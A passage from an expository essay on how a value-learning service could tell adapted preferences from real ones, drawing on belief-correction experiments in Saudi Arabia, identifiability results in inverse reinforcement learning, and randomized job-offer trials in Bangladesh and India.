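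The study gives qualified support to the claim that beliefs affect ratings. The researchers discarded more than 40 per cent of the participants and used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious about driving in general. But people who saw the crash wrote more critically about this car's skills, so at least part of the effect probably came from beliefs about the car. The experiment did not correct a false belief, however, since nobody established which video gave the truer picture.

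### Correcting a belief in Saudi Arabia

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) corrected a mistaken belief. They anonymously surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63 per cent of the others in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, then offered every man a choice between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

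Of the men who heard the true figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who did not. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21 to 34 per cent. Among men who had overestimated it, the rate fell from 31 to 28 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if the correction worked by changing beliefs.

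Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men again. Those who had heard the true figure still believed that more of their neighbours supported women working.

| What the men reported about their wives | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |

The last difference was too small to rule out chance. It is also unclear how much of the rest came from the corrected belief and how much from the job service itself, since more of these men had signed up for it.

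A second experiment closely resembles the woman's case. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work interviewing people, either by phone from home or face to face in shopping malls. The mall job paid 20 per cent more, and the company covered the transport. Before the women chose, the company told all of them that it supported a government plan to bring more women into work. It also told a random half that, in a national survey, 82 per cent of young married men said women should be allowed to work outside the home.

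The share of women who chose the mall job rose from 18 per cent without the survey result to 33 per cent with it, and the share who turned up for the job rose from 15 to 27 per cent. If all the women were alike, the softmax rule implies that the information raised the utility of the mall job by about 0.8 relative to the home job. The information may instead have completely changed the minds of about 15 per cent of the women and had no effect on the others.

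A value learner that recorded "prefers home work" before the women were told this one fact would have been wrong about some of them. But two thirds of the informed women still chose to work from home, and the experiment can't show whether their preferences were settled or adapted, or whether they had other false beliefs. The researchers also didn't measure what the women believed about men's opinions, so we can't check whether those who switched were the ones who had been wrong. Some women may have taken the extra message as a hint about which job the company wanted them to choose, though that seems a weaker reason to turn up on the day.

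Underestimating support for women's work seems to be common. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that male and female students surveyed at King Saud University in Riyadh also underestimated it. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family, so a correction that works for one belief may not be needed for another.

True information can also make women less willing to take a job. The Egyptian women in Majbouri's survey greatly underestimated their husbands' objections to mixed workplaces. If a service corrected this belief, fewer of them might choose such jobs.

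### Which facts to correct

Suppose the woman overestimates the risk and also doesn't know that the office often pays its staff late, a fact that would lower the office's value to her by 1. If the service corrects only the risk, it predicts that she will pick the office 73 per cent of the time. If it corrects both beliefs, the office is worth 1.4 to her and the prediction falls to 50 per cent. A company that earns a fee for filling office jobs could therefore get the result it wanted by choosing which true facts to tell her.

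Dandekar and colleagues distinguish informing raters from manipulating them by whether the examples represent how the AI actually behaves. They recommend showing raters a fair sample of its behaviour, including its failures. The job service could similarly tell the woman what happened to a random sample of women who took the office job, instead of introducing her to the three who liked it best. It should also correct her mistaken beliefs about working from home. If she thinks her home job is more secure than it is, leaving that belief uncorrected biases the test against the office job.

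Before correcting her, the service should make sure she is the one who is mistaken. The 10 per cent risk may be an average over all women in the office, while those on the evening shift she would work face a risk of 30 per cent. Her expected utility is then 1.2, and the prediction falls from 73 to 45 per cent. She may also have heard from a neighbour about a manager who doesn't appear in the company's statistics. Asking her why she believes the risk is 50 per cent could reveal information the service lacks.

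A single true fact can do more than correct a belief. Bursztyn and colleagues raise this possibility about their own experiment. Among the 65 men who had said that women should not be allowed to work outside the home, hearing the true figure raised sign-ups from about 11 per cent to 22, though in so small a group this could be chance. The figure may have persuaded some of them that they were wrong about women's work, or they may have kept their opinion and worried less about what the neighbours would think. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they did not ask for the men's opinions again.

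The job service could ask the woman how risky she thinks the office is and whether she thinks women should work in offices, before and after it informs her about the risk. If only the first answer changes, the service has probably just corrected a belief. If the second changes too, it may have persuaded her, and the company should not report the result as the effect of correcting a mistake about risk.

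### Could anyone have all the facts?

Baber defines a preference in terms of what a person would choose given all the relevant information. Some philosophers go further and say that what is good for a person is what she would want if she fully understood every life open to her. Two papers from the 1990s argue that nobody could have that understanding.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that a person may need to know what it is like to live a life to know how good it is. He also argues that some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who has lived many different lives can't experience an Amish life the way someone who has never known the alternatives does. Sobel considers letting the person forget each life before starting the next, then remember them all at the end. But he doubts that someone who suddenly remembered many lives at once would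 judge them well.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that taking in so much information would change a person's character. The person might then care about quite different things, and it isn't clear why her new opinion should count for the person she was before. Which lives a person can appreciate also depends on her character, and there may be no single character that can appreciate them all.

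The philosopher Peter Railton's version of the theory is a partial reply. He asks what the fully informed person would want her actual, less informed self to want, which allows for their different needs. But it still requires a person who has taken in all the information, so it does not remove Sobel's difficulty.

A better reply for the job service is that it only needs to compare two jobs, not whole lives. The woman can read about the risk, the hours and the late pay in a few minutes without becoming a different person. The service can add facts one at a time, starting with those most likely to matter, and see whether its prediction settles. If the prediction goes from 20 per cent to 73, then to 50, and stays near 50 as the service adds more facts, the remaining ones probably matter little. If the prediction keeps changing by large amounts, the service should report a range.

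Sobel's point still applies to information that a person may get only from experience. The woman can read that the office is noisy and that the other staff eat lunch together, but she may not know whether she would like working there until she has tried it.

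## What past behaviour cannot settle, and the assumptions that fill the gap

The calculations so far treated each of the woman's choices separately. But many choices about work bring benefits only later, as when someone trains for a year to get a better job. A service that followed her for years could use the connections between her earlier choices and their later results. Even a perfect record of her behaviour can't show what she wants, though, because several accounts of her wants fit it equally well and imply different choices when she is given a new option.

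The usual method for finding a person's reward function from such records is inverse reinforcement learning, which divides her life into situations called *states*. In each state $s$ she takes an action $a$, which gives her a reward $r(s,a)$ and takes her to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities are the *dynamics* of her environment. As before, the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The learner guesses a reward function, works out how a person with that reward would behave, and adjusts the guess until this behaviour matches what she did.

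The method can work well. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But those travellers were choosing among existing roads, whereas the option-set test concerns options that the person has never had.

### Two rewards, one history

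Suppose the learner finds a reward function $r$ that matches everything the person did. Rawat and Rust explain that many others match equally well. Take any function $h$ that gives each state a number. The reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$. AI researchers call this change *reward shaping*. It works like a deposit. In each period the person pays $h$ for the state she is in and gets back the discounted $h$ of the state she moves to. Each refund cancels the next payment, so over a lifetime only the payment for her starting state remains. Every plan she could follow from there gets worse by the same amount, and her ranking of the plans stays the same.

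Suppose a woman lives in a village, and in each period she can stay at home, for a reward of 0, or apply for work in the city, for a reward of −1. City firms reject everyone from her village, so her applications always fail. Living in the city gives a reward of 0.5 per period and involves no further choices. The discount factor is 0.9, and she always takes the best action, with no random shocks. She stays at home, because applying has a negative reward and never gets her to the city.

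Now set $h$ to 5 for the city and 0 for home. The reward for a period of city life becomes

$$0.5 + 0.9 \times 5 - 5 = 0$$

The reward for staying is still 0 and the reward for applying is still −1, because both actions lead back home, where $h$ is 0. A woman with this new reward function gets no reward from city life, but she behaves just like the woman who values it at 0.5.

Then the firms change their policy and every application succeeds. A reward of 0.5 in every period adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5, and she would start to receive it one period after applying. The value of applying is therefore

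$$-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5 \quad \text{if city life pays } 0.5$$

$$-1 + 0.9 \times 0 = -1 \quad \text{if city life pays } 0$$

Staying at home for good is worth 0, so she applies if the reward for city life is 0.5 and stays if it is 0. A service that used her record to predict her choice could predict either one, depending on which reward function its software happened to find.

Every other value for city life fits her record too. If city life is worth $c$ a period, applying is worth $9c - 1$, so she would apply whenever $c$ is above 1/9, or about 0.11. Her behaviour while the firms rejected everyone doesn't help to show whether $c$ is above or below that. Watching women who already live in the city doesn't help either, because in this example they have no choices to make.

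The prediction goes wrong because $r_h$ uses the old chances of reaching the city. Arriving there earns a refund of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but the old chance of arriving was zero, so the reward for applying never included it. Rawat and Rust note that the original version of reward shaping attaches the refund to each actual move. A learner that stored "4.5 for moving from home to the city" would value applying at 3.5 under the new policy, whichever of the two rewards it had found. But her record gives no reason to store that number rather than any other.

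*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that shaping also leaves behaviour unchanged under the softmax rule. Shaping adds the same amount to the total value of every action in a state, and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between these values. Kang also cites a proof that this is the only ambiguity in the softmax model if the dynamics and the discount factor are known. In every state, behaviour gives one fewer comparison than there are rewards to find. With five actions, for example, it gives four comparisons for five rewards.

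More data of the same kind doesn't supply the missing number. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a common class of reward functions, the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of histories the learner observes. But they weight each error by how well the data can detect it. In the village, an error about city life would have zero weight.

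### Questions a learner can still answer

Past behaviour is enough to answer some questions. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that a learner can work out from that behaviour how much better one policy is than another for the person, provided that she starts from the same place and the dynamics don't change. While the firms still reject everyone, staying at home is worth 0 and applying in every period is worth −1/(1 − 0.9), or −10. Both figures are the same whether the reward for city life is 0.5 or 0. The service can therefore tell the woman that applying is a waste of effort without knowing what she thinks of the city.

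Their proof uses the simplest reward function that fits, the logarithm of each action's probability. The woman with the home job picks home work 80 per cent of the time and no paid work 20 per cent, so these rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. The difference is 1.39, the utility of home work in the earlier calculations. Someone with these rewards would act as if the future didn't matter, yet make the same choices as someone who plans carefully.

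A learner can also predict what happens when an option disappears, because the remaining actions still lead where they used to. It can predict the effect of a bonus of known size for an existing job too, because adding the same number to two equivalent rewards leaves them equivalent. But the option-set test adds an option, and in the village this changes the dynamics, because applying used to lead nowhere and now leads to the city.

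Past behaviour can't settle comparisons between states, even if nothing changes. If city life has a reward of 0.5, a woman in the city is better off than a woman at home by 5, and if it has a reward of 0, they are equally well off. A government couldn't learn from this behaviour how much the firms' policy had harmed the village, however long it watched. An engineer can check whether the data identify the answer to such a question by computing it with several different functions $h$. If the results differ, the data don't identify the answer.

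The problem also shows up in robotics. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations. One training method mixed the old dynamics into the reward, and the robot failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method tried to separate the reward from $h$, and that robot learned to crawl. The proof behind the second method assumes that moves involve no chance and that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out a cost for applying. Kang adds that the data must connect the states well enough. Nobody in the village ever moved to the city, so this method couldn't recover the value of city life either.

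### Watching people in two environments

A learner might get the missing number by watching the woman somewhere else. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who can freely design the environments needs only a few of them to remove this kind of ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers two softmax choosers who have the same reward function but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. If their situations differ enough, at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out exactly when two environments are different enough.

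In the city example, suppose half of all applications succeed. Applying is worthwhile only if city life is worth more than 1/(9 × 0.5), or 0.22 a period. If a quarter succeed, it must be worth more than 0.44. A woman who applies when the success rate is a half but not when it is a quarter must therefore value city life at between 0.22 and 0.44 a period. Comparing a patient woman with an impatient one would not help, because neither would apply while every application fails.

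These results all require the reward function to be the same in both environments, and an adapted preference breaks that condition. Suppose the woman values city life at only 0.05 because she could never get there, but would value it at 0.5 after living there for a year. When the firms start to accept everyone, applying is worth 9 × 0.05 − 1, or −0.55, so she stays at home. Any value below 0.11 explains her behaviour in both environments, so the learner concludes that she doesn't want city life. As long as she stays at home, she won't acquire the taste for city life that would reveal the mistake.

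Using a different person for the second environment can cause the opposite error. A woman who grew up where applications succeed may value city life at 0.5 and apply at once. A learner that assumes both women have the same reward function will wrongly predict that the village woman applies too. After a year in the city, she might come to value life there at 0.5 as well.

If tastes differ between environments, the learner may find that no reward function fits, but it can only get this warning if it has more data than unknowns. If her choices follow the softmax rule and staying at home counts as 0, the learner has two unknowns, the cost of applying and the value of city life. Some pair of values will always fit her application rates in two environments, even if her tastes changed in between. With a third environment, the learner could predict her application rate and find that the prediction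 was wrong. The error might still have another cause, such as her false belief about her chances or the learner's wrong guess about how much she discounts the future.

### If she doesn't act on her wants

So far we have assumed that the woman acts on her wants, apart from some random variation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split a person into a reward function, which represents her wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes her habits, biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the person wants.

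A woman who always stays at home may have no wants and stay regardless. She may also want exactly what she does at each moment and be good at getting it, or she may hate everything she does and always pick the worst action. Observing her in more environments can't rule out any of these accounts, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes the learner knows what she would do in every state. They also show that, whatever the learner does for her, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and gives the learner at least half the maximum possible regret.

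When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. By this measure, no account that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than the absurd ones, because every such account has to produce her behaviour, and a program that does so needs only a little extra code to produce any of the absurd accounts. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little code. An account in which she wants to avoid home work and is good at getting what she doesn't want is therefore almost as simple as one in which she wants home work and is good at getting what she wants.

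They also argue that the account a sensible observer would give is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible account has to include that difference.

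This is the weakest part of their case, and they present it as a conjecture. Their evidence shows that a sensible account is long, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might work by representing what people want and where they go wrong. Simplicity would then favour the sensible account, but only slightly, because a program can build the absurd accounts from the behaviour with little extra code. The difference in length would be small enough that a different programming language might reverse the order.

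Reversed signs matter when learning preferences, because a value learner acts on the reward function as well as predicting from it. A learner that thinks the woman wants home work would help her find it, and one that thinks she wants to avoid it would keep it from her. A physicist could also reverse two signs in a good theory and get the same predictions, but *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses such a pair of theories and says that it makes no practical difference which one we use to predict.

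People infer what others want every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which the two call *normative assumptions*. For example, people might assume that someone who trips on the stairs did not want to fall. Engineers could give a learner such assumptions, and this is probably good enough for most everyday behaviour.

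Adapted preferences are harder because observers don't agree about them. Nussbaum and Baber knew the same facts about Jayamma but disagreed about whether her wants had changed or she was making the best of a bad situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If the engineers and users of a job service come from different places, the engineers may make assumptions that the users would not choose.

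Even sensible accounts of one person can differ. Suppose the woman with the home job has had many office offers and accepts 20 per cent of them. If she compares the two jobs every time, office work is worth 0 to her. But she may take home work out of habit 73 per cent of the time and compare the jobs only in the other 27 per cent. To accept 20 per cent of offers overall, she must then choose office work in 73 per cent of her comparisons (0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.20), which makes it worth 2.4 to her.

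Offering higher pay might help, because a habit that ignored pay would keep the office share below 27 per cent at any wage. But a habit that weakened as pay rose would fit the data as well as no habit at all. To tell these two cases apart, the service has to assume something about how habits work.

### Five assumptions

A learner that reports a single answer relies on assumptions like these, whether or not its designers wrote them down. Each assumption lets the learner infer more from the same record of past behaviour, but can also shift the result in a particular direction.

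With a *normalised reward*, the learner sets the reward of one action in each state, usually to 0, and measures the others against it. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can spoil predictions about a new environment even when the model fits the old one perfectly. Kang is right about an office job that the woman has already had the chance to take, since the choice of zero makes no difference there. Rawat and Rust are right about the city example, where setting the only action in the city to 0 is the same as assuming that she gets nothing out of city life.

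Setting the reward for one action to 0 is sometimes easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which the researchers set the reward for quitting the story to 0. A job service has no action whose reward can be set to 0 so easily, since even having no paid work may be quite different for someone living among relatives in a village than for someone living alone in a city.

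The assumption that tastes are fixed conflicts with what psychologists believe. Franklin and colleagues list a person's surroundings, skills and past behaviour among the causes of preference, and note that people often start doing something before they come to prefer it. The assumption may still be reasonable for a choice made next week.

Economists usually get *known beliefs* by assuming that people's expectations match the real probabilities. The alternative is to infer beliefs from a known goal, as in the Lunar Lander experiment. Rawat and Rust cite a similar study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve, given that the players clearly want to win. The service doesn't know what the woman wants or what she believes.

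The *rationality level* is how often and how carefully she compares her options. Using *similar people as a comparison* gives the learner data on jobs she has never been offered, but those people may have had different options while their tastes formed.

Suppose that women like the one with the home job choose the office 20 per cent of the time when it is offered. Under all five assumptions, the service concludes that their preference for home work is settled. To show how much each assumption matters, the last column of the table replaces one at a time, using figures from the earlier examples where they exist.

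| Assumption | What it buys | Verdict it tilts towards | Office share if the service replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reward | One reward function instead of many | Settled, if the unfamiliar life gets a 0 | 20% |
| Fixed tastes | Old choices can predict new ones, and data from several environments can be combined | Settled | 60% after a year in the office |
| Known beliefs | Separates what she wants from what she expects | Settled, because a false fear looks like dislike | 73% with her fear corrected |
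| Rationality level: she compares the jobs every time | Turns how often she picks a job into a utility | Settled, because habit looks like dislike | 73% if she stopped acting on habit |
| Similar people as comparison | Data on options she never had | Whatever the comparison group prefers | 65% |

The 65 per cent is an invented figure for women in a district where offices have hired women for decades. If the service instead compared her with women who, like her, had never had an office job, this assumption would also favour a settled preference.

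In their usual form, most of these assumptions favour the conclusion that the woman already wants what she has. An engineer may think the standard settings are neutral, but together they make an adapted preference hard to find. A service that put every refusal down to fear or habit would have the opposite bias, and could find a hidden wish for office work in anyone.

### Reporting the range

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a way to report such results. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the data and treat it as the truth. Their method keeps the whole set. It finds the largest error each possible answer could have under any reward function in the set, and chooses the answer for which that error is smallest. They call the chosen answer's largest error the *uninformativeness*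 of the data for the question.

In the city example, suppose the set contains only the two reward functions above, so applying is worth either 3.5 or −1. The best single answer is the midpoint, 1.25, and the uninformativeness is 2.25. Neither reward function gives 1.25, so that value is wrong for every woman who could have produced the record. It is useful only together with the 2.25, which shows that applying could be worth a lot to her or do her harm.

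The result depends on the size of the set. If the reward for city life could be anything from 0 to 1 a period, the value of applying could be anything from −1 to 8, and the uninformativeness would double to 4.5. Lazzati and Metelli limit all rewards to between 0 and 1, but her behaviour provides no such limit. If the service assumed nothing about her planner, every reward function would fit, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, and the range would be as wide as the limits allowed. So the method can't replace the assumptions, but it shows how much uncertainty remains after the service has made them.

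For the office job, the service could start from the table and report that between 20 and 73 per cent of women like her would choose the office, with the assumption behind each figure. It should also change two assumptions at a time, because two small errors can add up. Suppose the women compare the jobs only half the time, and also believe the risk of a bad outcome is 50 per cent when it is 10. For the overall share to be the same 20 per cent, they must choose the office 40 per cent of the times they compare, even though they overestimate the risk. If they compared every time and knew the true risk, the share would be 94 per cent.

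With a range from 20 to 94 per cent, the service can't justify either hiding office jobs from her or recommending them strongly. It can narrow the range by checking the assumptions that affect the result most. It can skip the normalised reward, which doesn't affect this question. It can ask her how risky she thinks the office is, and if she says 10 per cent, it can discard the high figures that depend on her fear. Before using women in the other district as a comparison, it can look up how long offices there have hired women. It has no similar check for the assumption that her tastes are fixed, because her record includes no period of office work.

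## Giving people the option and watching what they do

The job service can create the missing record by giving women office jobs and watching what they choose afterwards. A real offer is the strongest form of the test because the service can observe women's choices instead of using their answers about imaginary jobs to estimate how they feel about working away from home. If it asks them again after some months of office work, it can also check whether their tastes are fixed.

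The test still needs a fair comparison, which women who already work in offices don't provide. If the company draws lots among women on a single list to decide who gets the offer, the winners and losers will be alike on average in their tastes, beliefs and families. Any later difference too large to be due to chance must then come from the offer.

### Running the test

1. **Measure the preference with stakes.** The company asks each woman which job she would take next month at several rates of pay. It then picks one of the questions at random and gives her what she chose. Any answer might count, so she has a reason to answer truthfully.
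2. **Randomise the option.** The company draws lots to decide who gets an office job.
3. **Allow a trial period.** The winners work in the office for some months and can return to home work whenever they like.
4. **Measure again later.** The company repeats the first step with everyone some months after the trial. An answer on the last day might reflect novelty or gratitude.
5. **Compare with a control group.** Suppose the share choosing the office rises from 20 to 45 per cent among the winners, but also from 20 to 30 per cent among the losers, perhaps because a new bus route has opened. The trial then accounts for 15 points of the rise, not 25.

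The comparison has to include every winner, even those who never went to the office. If 30 winners in 100 go and the company compares only those 30 with the losers, it is comparing keen women with a group that includes both keen and reluctant women. If the winners as a whole end up 12 points above the losers on average, and the offer changed only the women who went, then the trial moved those women by an average of 12/0.3, or 40 points. The assumption that the offer changed only those women is another exclusion restriction, and it fails if women learn something from an offer they never take up.

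### Six weeks of work in a refugee camp

In *Household Preferences for Women's Employment*, Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps with married couples in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. Most people in the camps fled violence in Myanmar, and the law restricts their paid work. Only 1 per cent of the women in the study had worked in Myanmar, compared with 66 per cent of the men.

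The researchers recruited 1,080 couples in which both spouses were willing to work. They randomised by small neighbourhood, giving 720 couples a job and 360 only a weekly survey and a small payment for answering it. A second draw decided whether the job went to the husband or the wife. For six weeks, the worker spent about four hours a day, four days a week, recording what fifteen neighbours of the same sex were doing, on picture sheets that required no reading. The job paid 300 taka (about $3) a day, and more than 90 per cent of the workers completed their sheets each week.

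Fifteen months after the job ended, the researchers returned to couples who had received work and made a surprise offer of one more week of work, at 200 taka a day, for only one person in each couple. They asked each spouse in private who should have it, then raised the wage offered to the spouse not chosen in steps until the person answering switched. A computer picked at random among the two spouses' answers and an extra wage that neither had named, so either spouse's choice could be carried out and neither could work out what the other had said.

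The results compare couples in which the wife had done the original job with couples in which the husband had done it.

| | Husband had worked | Wife had worked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who wanted the week's job themselves | 64.5% | 83.8% | 19.3 points |
| Men who wanted their wife to have it | 25.0% | 50.8% | 25.8 points |
| Women who would want a six-month job themselves | 40.7% | 69.6% | 28.9 points |
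| Men who would want their wife to have a six-month job | 29.0% | 50.4% | 21.4 points |

The paper's introduction gives the first difference as 19.1 points, the figure from an earlier version. The samples were small (215 women and 217 men for the week's job), so the true difference could be between about 7 and 32 points for women and between 12 and 40 for men.

The wage questions measured how strongly people felt. Men who had done the job would on average pass it to their wives only if the wives earned 126 taka a day more than they would, 63 per cent above the base wage. Men whose wives had worked were close to indifferent. Women who had worked wanted their husbands to earn an extra 139 taka before they would give up the job, compared with 19 taka for women whose husbands had worked. Hsu and colleagues note that people could have held out for a higher wage, but this would not affect their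 first answer about who should work.

The paper also reports that 71 per cent of men and 59 per cent of women would rather the man took a six-month job. These figures come from the 15-month visit and describe couples in which the husband had worked, although BFI's *Household Preferences for Women's Employment* (2026), a brief from the institute that published the paper, presents them as baseline preferences. They are what remains when the 29.0 and 40.7 per cent in the table are subtracted from 100. The researchers treat these couples as the closest to ordinary life, where the husband usually has the job.

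The experiment therefore has no record of each couple's preference before the draw about who should work. The two groups were alike on average, so comparing them is still fair, but nobody can say which people changed their minds.

The kind of job mattered about as much as the experience. Among women whose husbands had worked, the share who wanted the job themselves was 24 percentage points lower for a six-month job than for a one-week job. The researchers attribute this to the length of the job, although the six-month job was also hypothetical. A value learner that recorded only "prefers that her husband works", and not which job, would be wrong about many of these women.

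### Whose preference moved?

The researchers made the surprise offer only to couples who had received work, not to the 360 who had received none, so the 25.8-point difference between the men has more than one possible explanation. Husbands may have warmed to the idea of a working wife after seeing it, or men who had done the job themselves may have enjoyed it and wanted it back.

The wives' work explains the whole difference if men in couples with no job would have chosen their wives 25 per cent of the time, but only about half of it if they would have done so 38 per cent of the time. The missing group also matters for a value learner, because most of the people it serves will have had neither experience.

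The offer was also for the same type of work with the same organisation. A husband might pass the job to his wife because she already knows how to do it, or because the couple think of it as hers. Hsu and colleagues accept that such inertia may explain part of the result, but they doubt it explains everything, because men's opinions about women's work in general had also changed.

When the researchers asked what was bad about a woman working outside the home, 24 per cent of the men who had worked mentioned less time for housework, and 16 per cent mentioned tension at home. Among men whose wives had worked, these shares were 9 and 7 percentage points lower. The lower shares are consistent with a corrected belief, since the husbands had not taken on more housework during the six weeks.

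The women's opinions changed much less than their choices. Of those whose husbands had worked, 85 per cent already saw nothing bad about women working. An earlier version of the paper, *Household Preferences for Female Employment* (2025), concluded that husbands' opposition had held women back, not the women's own preferences. In the 2026 version, the researchers write instead that working let women revise their beliefs about its costs and benefits. In the table of four explanations, the 2025 account is a missing option, office work, and the 2026 account is a mistaken belief about that work. Both conclusions come from the same experiment, which had no arm that could decide between them.

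Although the women answered in private, their husbands could still have influenced them. The random draw hid who had chosen what, but a husband would still know if his wife went out to work. A woman might have named her husband because she expected trouble at home if she worked.

The wellbeing measurements also fit poorly with the idea that the trial simply revealed what suited each couple. During the six weeks, mental wellbeing rose by 0.11 standard deviations among men who worked and 0.09 among women who worked. It rose by 0.10 among the wives of working men but did not change among the husbands of working women. Wives of working men also reported less abuse from their husbands, although that result could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

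A husband who had feared his wife's job could learn that it did him no harm, and so become more willing to let her have the next one. But based on these figures, he would still feel better if he took that job himself. Some husbands may have seen that their wives enjoyed the work and wanted them to have it again, but the experiment did not measure this.

### An offer is not yet an available option

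In Bangladesh, both spouses had agreed in advance that either could work, but most women who get a job offer have no such agreement. *Learning from Job Offers about Labor Supply Constraints* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2025) examines what happened when women in a West Bengal experiment said they wanted a job and then received one.

The researchers first described five data jobs, ranging from flexible home work to office work, and asked each woman which she would accept. They then drew lots to decide who would receive an offer and for which job, and made the offer only if the woman had said she would accept that job. Of the 1,250 women in the offer group, 15 per cent had said no to the job drawn for them, 42 per cent had said yes and started work, and 42 per cent had said yes but did not start. So about half of the women who received an offer never started the job.

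These women had given up nothing by saying yes, so in a second round 1,524 women chose between a job and a pressure cooker worth 900 rupees (about $10), or 8 per cent of an average household's monthly income. Each woman made seven such choices, and the researchers picked one at random to carry out. A woman who chose the job and then didn't start it got neither the wages nor the cooker. This happened to 25 per cent of the women who had received no offer in the first round and 20 per cent of those in the offer group (p = 0.036).

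Ho and colleagues conclude that an offer helps women predict what they will do, even if they never take the job. A woman might accept, then learn from her family that they won't let her take it. Only 36 per cent of the women said they had the final say over whether they worked. Their predictions improved about as much for sewing masks and other jobs unlike those they had been offered before, which suggests they had learned more about their situation than about data work. The improvement was also concentrated among better-educated women with their own phones, who were the least likely to find the tasks too hard. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

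They count every woman who chose the cooker as having predicted correctly, even if she took it because she wrongly thought her husband would object. The fall from 25 to 20 per cent could therefore come partly from caution. Suppose 50 of 100 women choose the job and half of them don't start, which makes 25 mistakes. If an earlier disappointment leads 10 of the 50 to take the cooker instead, and half of the remaining 40 don't start, there are 20 mistakes, although the women who still choose the job predict no better than before.

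In an option-set test, the company can offer a woman a job without giving her a real option to take it. In the first round, a learner that watched only who started work would have counted about half of the women who received offers as unwilling. A learner that relied on what they said would have kept sending them jobs they couldn't take. The company should record separately whether a woman said yes, whether anything stopped her, and whether she started.

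Removing the obvious practical obstacles may not be enough. In the experiment behind the World Bank post, Ho and Jalota offered jobs to 3,200 married women in Mumbai. The offices were for women only, allowed children and were five minutes' walk away. Even so, 27 per cent took up office jobs, while 56 per cent started when they could work from home. In *Male Social Status and Women's Work*, Field, Pande and colleagues found that in rural India a woman's work is seen as lowering men's social status, so a husband may object to a job however convenient it is for his wife.

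The company could test for such obstacles by trying to change the family's views without changing the job. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in rural Uttar Pradesh in which researchers showed women's relatives a promotional video, and take-up of a job rose by 7 percentage points, or 78 per cent. If a similar video for husbands raised the share of women who started at the office, many of the earlier refusals probably came from the family. To make sure, the company would have to keep the women from seeing the video, because they might learn something from it too.

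### Revealing a preference or creating one

Suppose the obstacles are gone and, after six months in the office, the woman prefers working there. She may have corrected a belief, an old adaptation may have worn off, or she may have adapted to the office as she once adapted to staying at home. In the last case, a value learner that relied on her new preference would again mistake an adapted preference for her true one.

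The West Bengal experiment shows how hard these are to tell apart. Two to three months after the first jobs ended, Ho and colleagues offered the women new ones. Among those randomly offered an office job, women whose first offer had been for more flexible work were 8 percentage points more likely to start than women who had received no first offer. The first offers had also made women's attitudes to work slightly less traditional, by 0.05 standard deviations on average and 0.11 among women who had started out more traditional. The researchers conclude that women's preference for flexible work can change and depends partly on whether they have worked.

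This is direct evidence against the assumption of fixed tastes, but it doesn't show that only tastes changed. Children in the offer group were 9 percentage points more likely to say their fathers had helped with cooking, cleaning or child care. Older children's attitudes had also become less traditional. If the family had become easier to persuade, some women may have started office jobs they had wanted all along.

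In Bangladesh, people tended to prefer the arrangement that the draw had given them. Among those who had worked, three quarters of the men and more than four fifths of the women wanted the next job for themselves. Because the draw was random, the two groups of couples must have had much the same preferences at first. At least one group's preferences had therefore changed, but an observer who met only one group would have had no sign of it.

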